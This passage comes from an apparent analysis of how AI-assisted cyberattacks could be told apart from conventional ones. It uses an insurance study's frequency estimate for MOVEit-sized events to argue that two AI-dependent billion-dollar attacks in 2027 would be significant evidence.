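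A catastrophe would also count against those who expect none, but only if AI gave the attackers something they would otherwise have lacked. Another attack like NotPetya, carried out by a skilled military team using its usual methods, would not be evidence about AI's effect. Billion-dollar events could provide evidence sooner. In their insurance study, Henderson and colleagues estimated that events the size of MOVEit happen about once every four years. If events of at least that size still came at that rate, the chance of two or more in a single year would be about 2.6%. Two in 2027, with good evidence that both attacks depended on AI, should therefore worry a sceptic even if neither was nearly as damaging as NotPetya.
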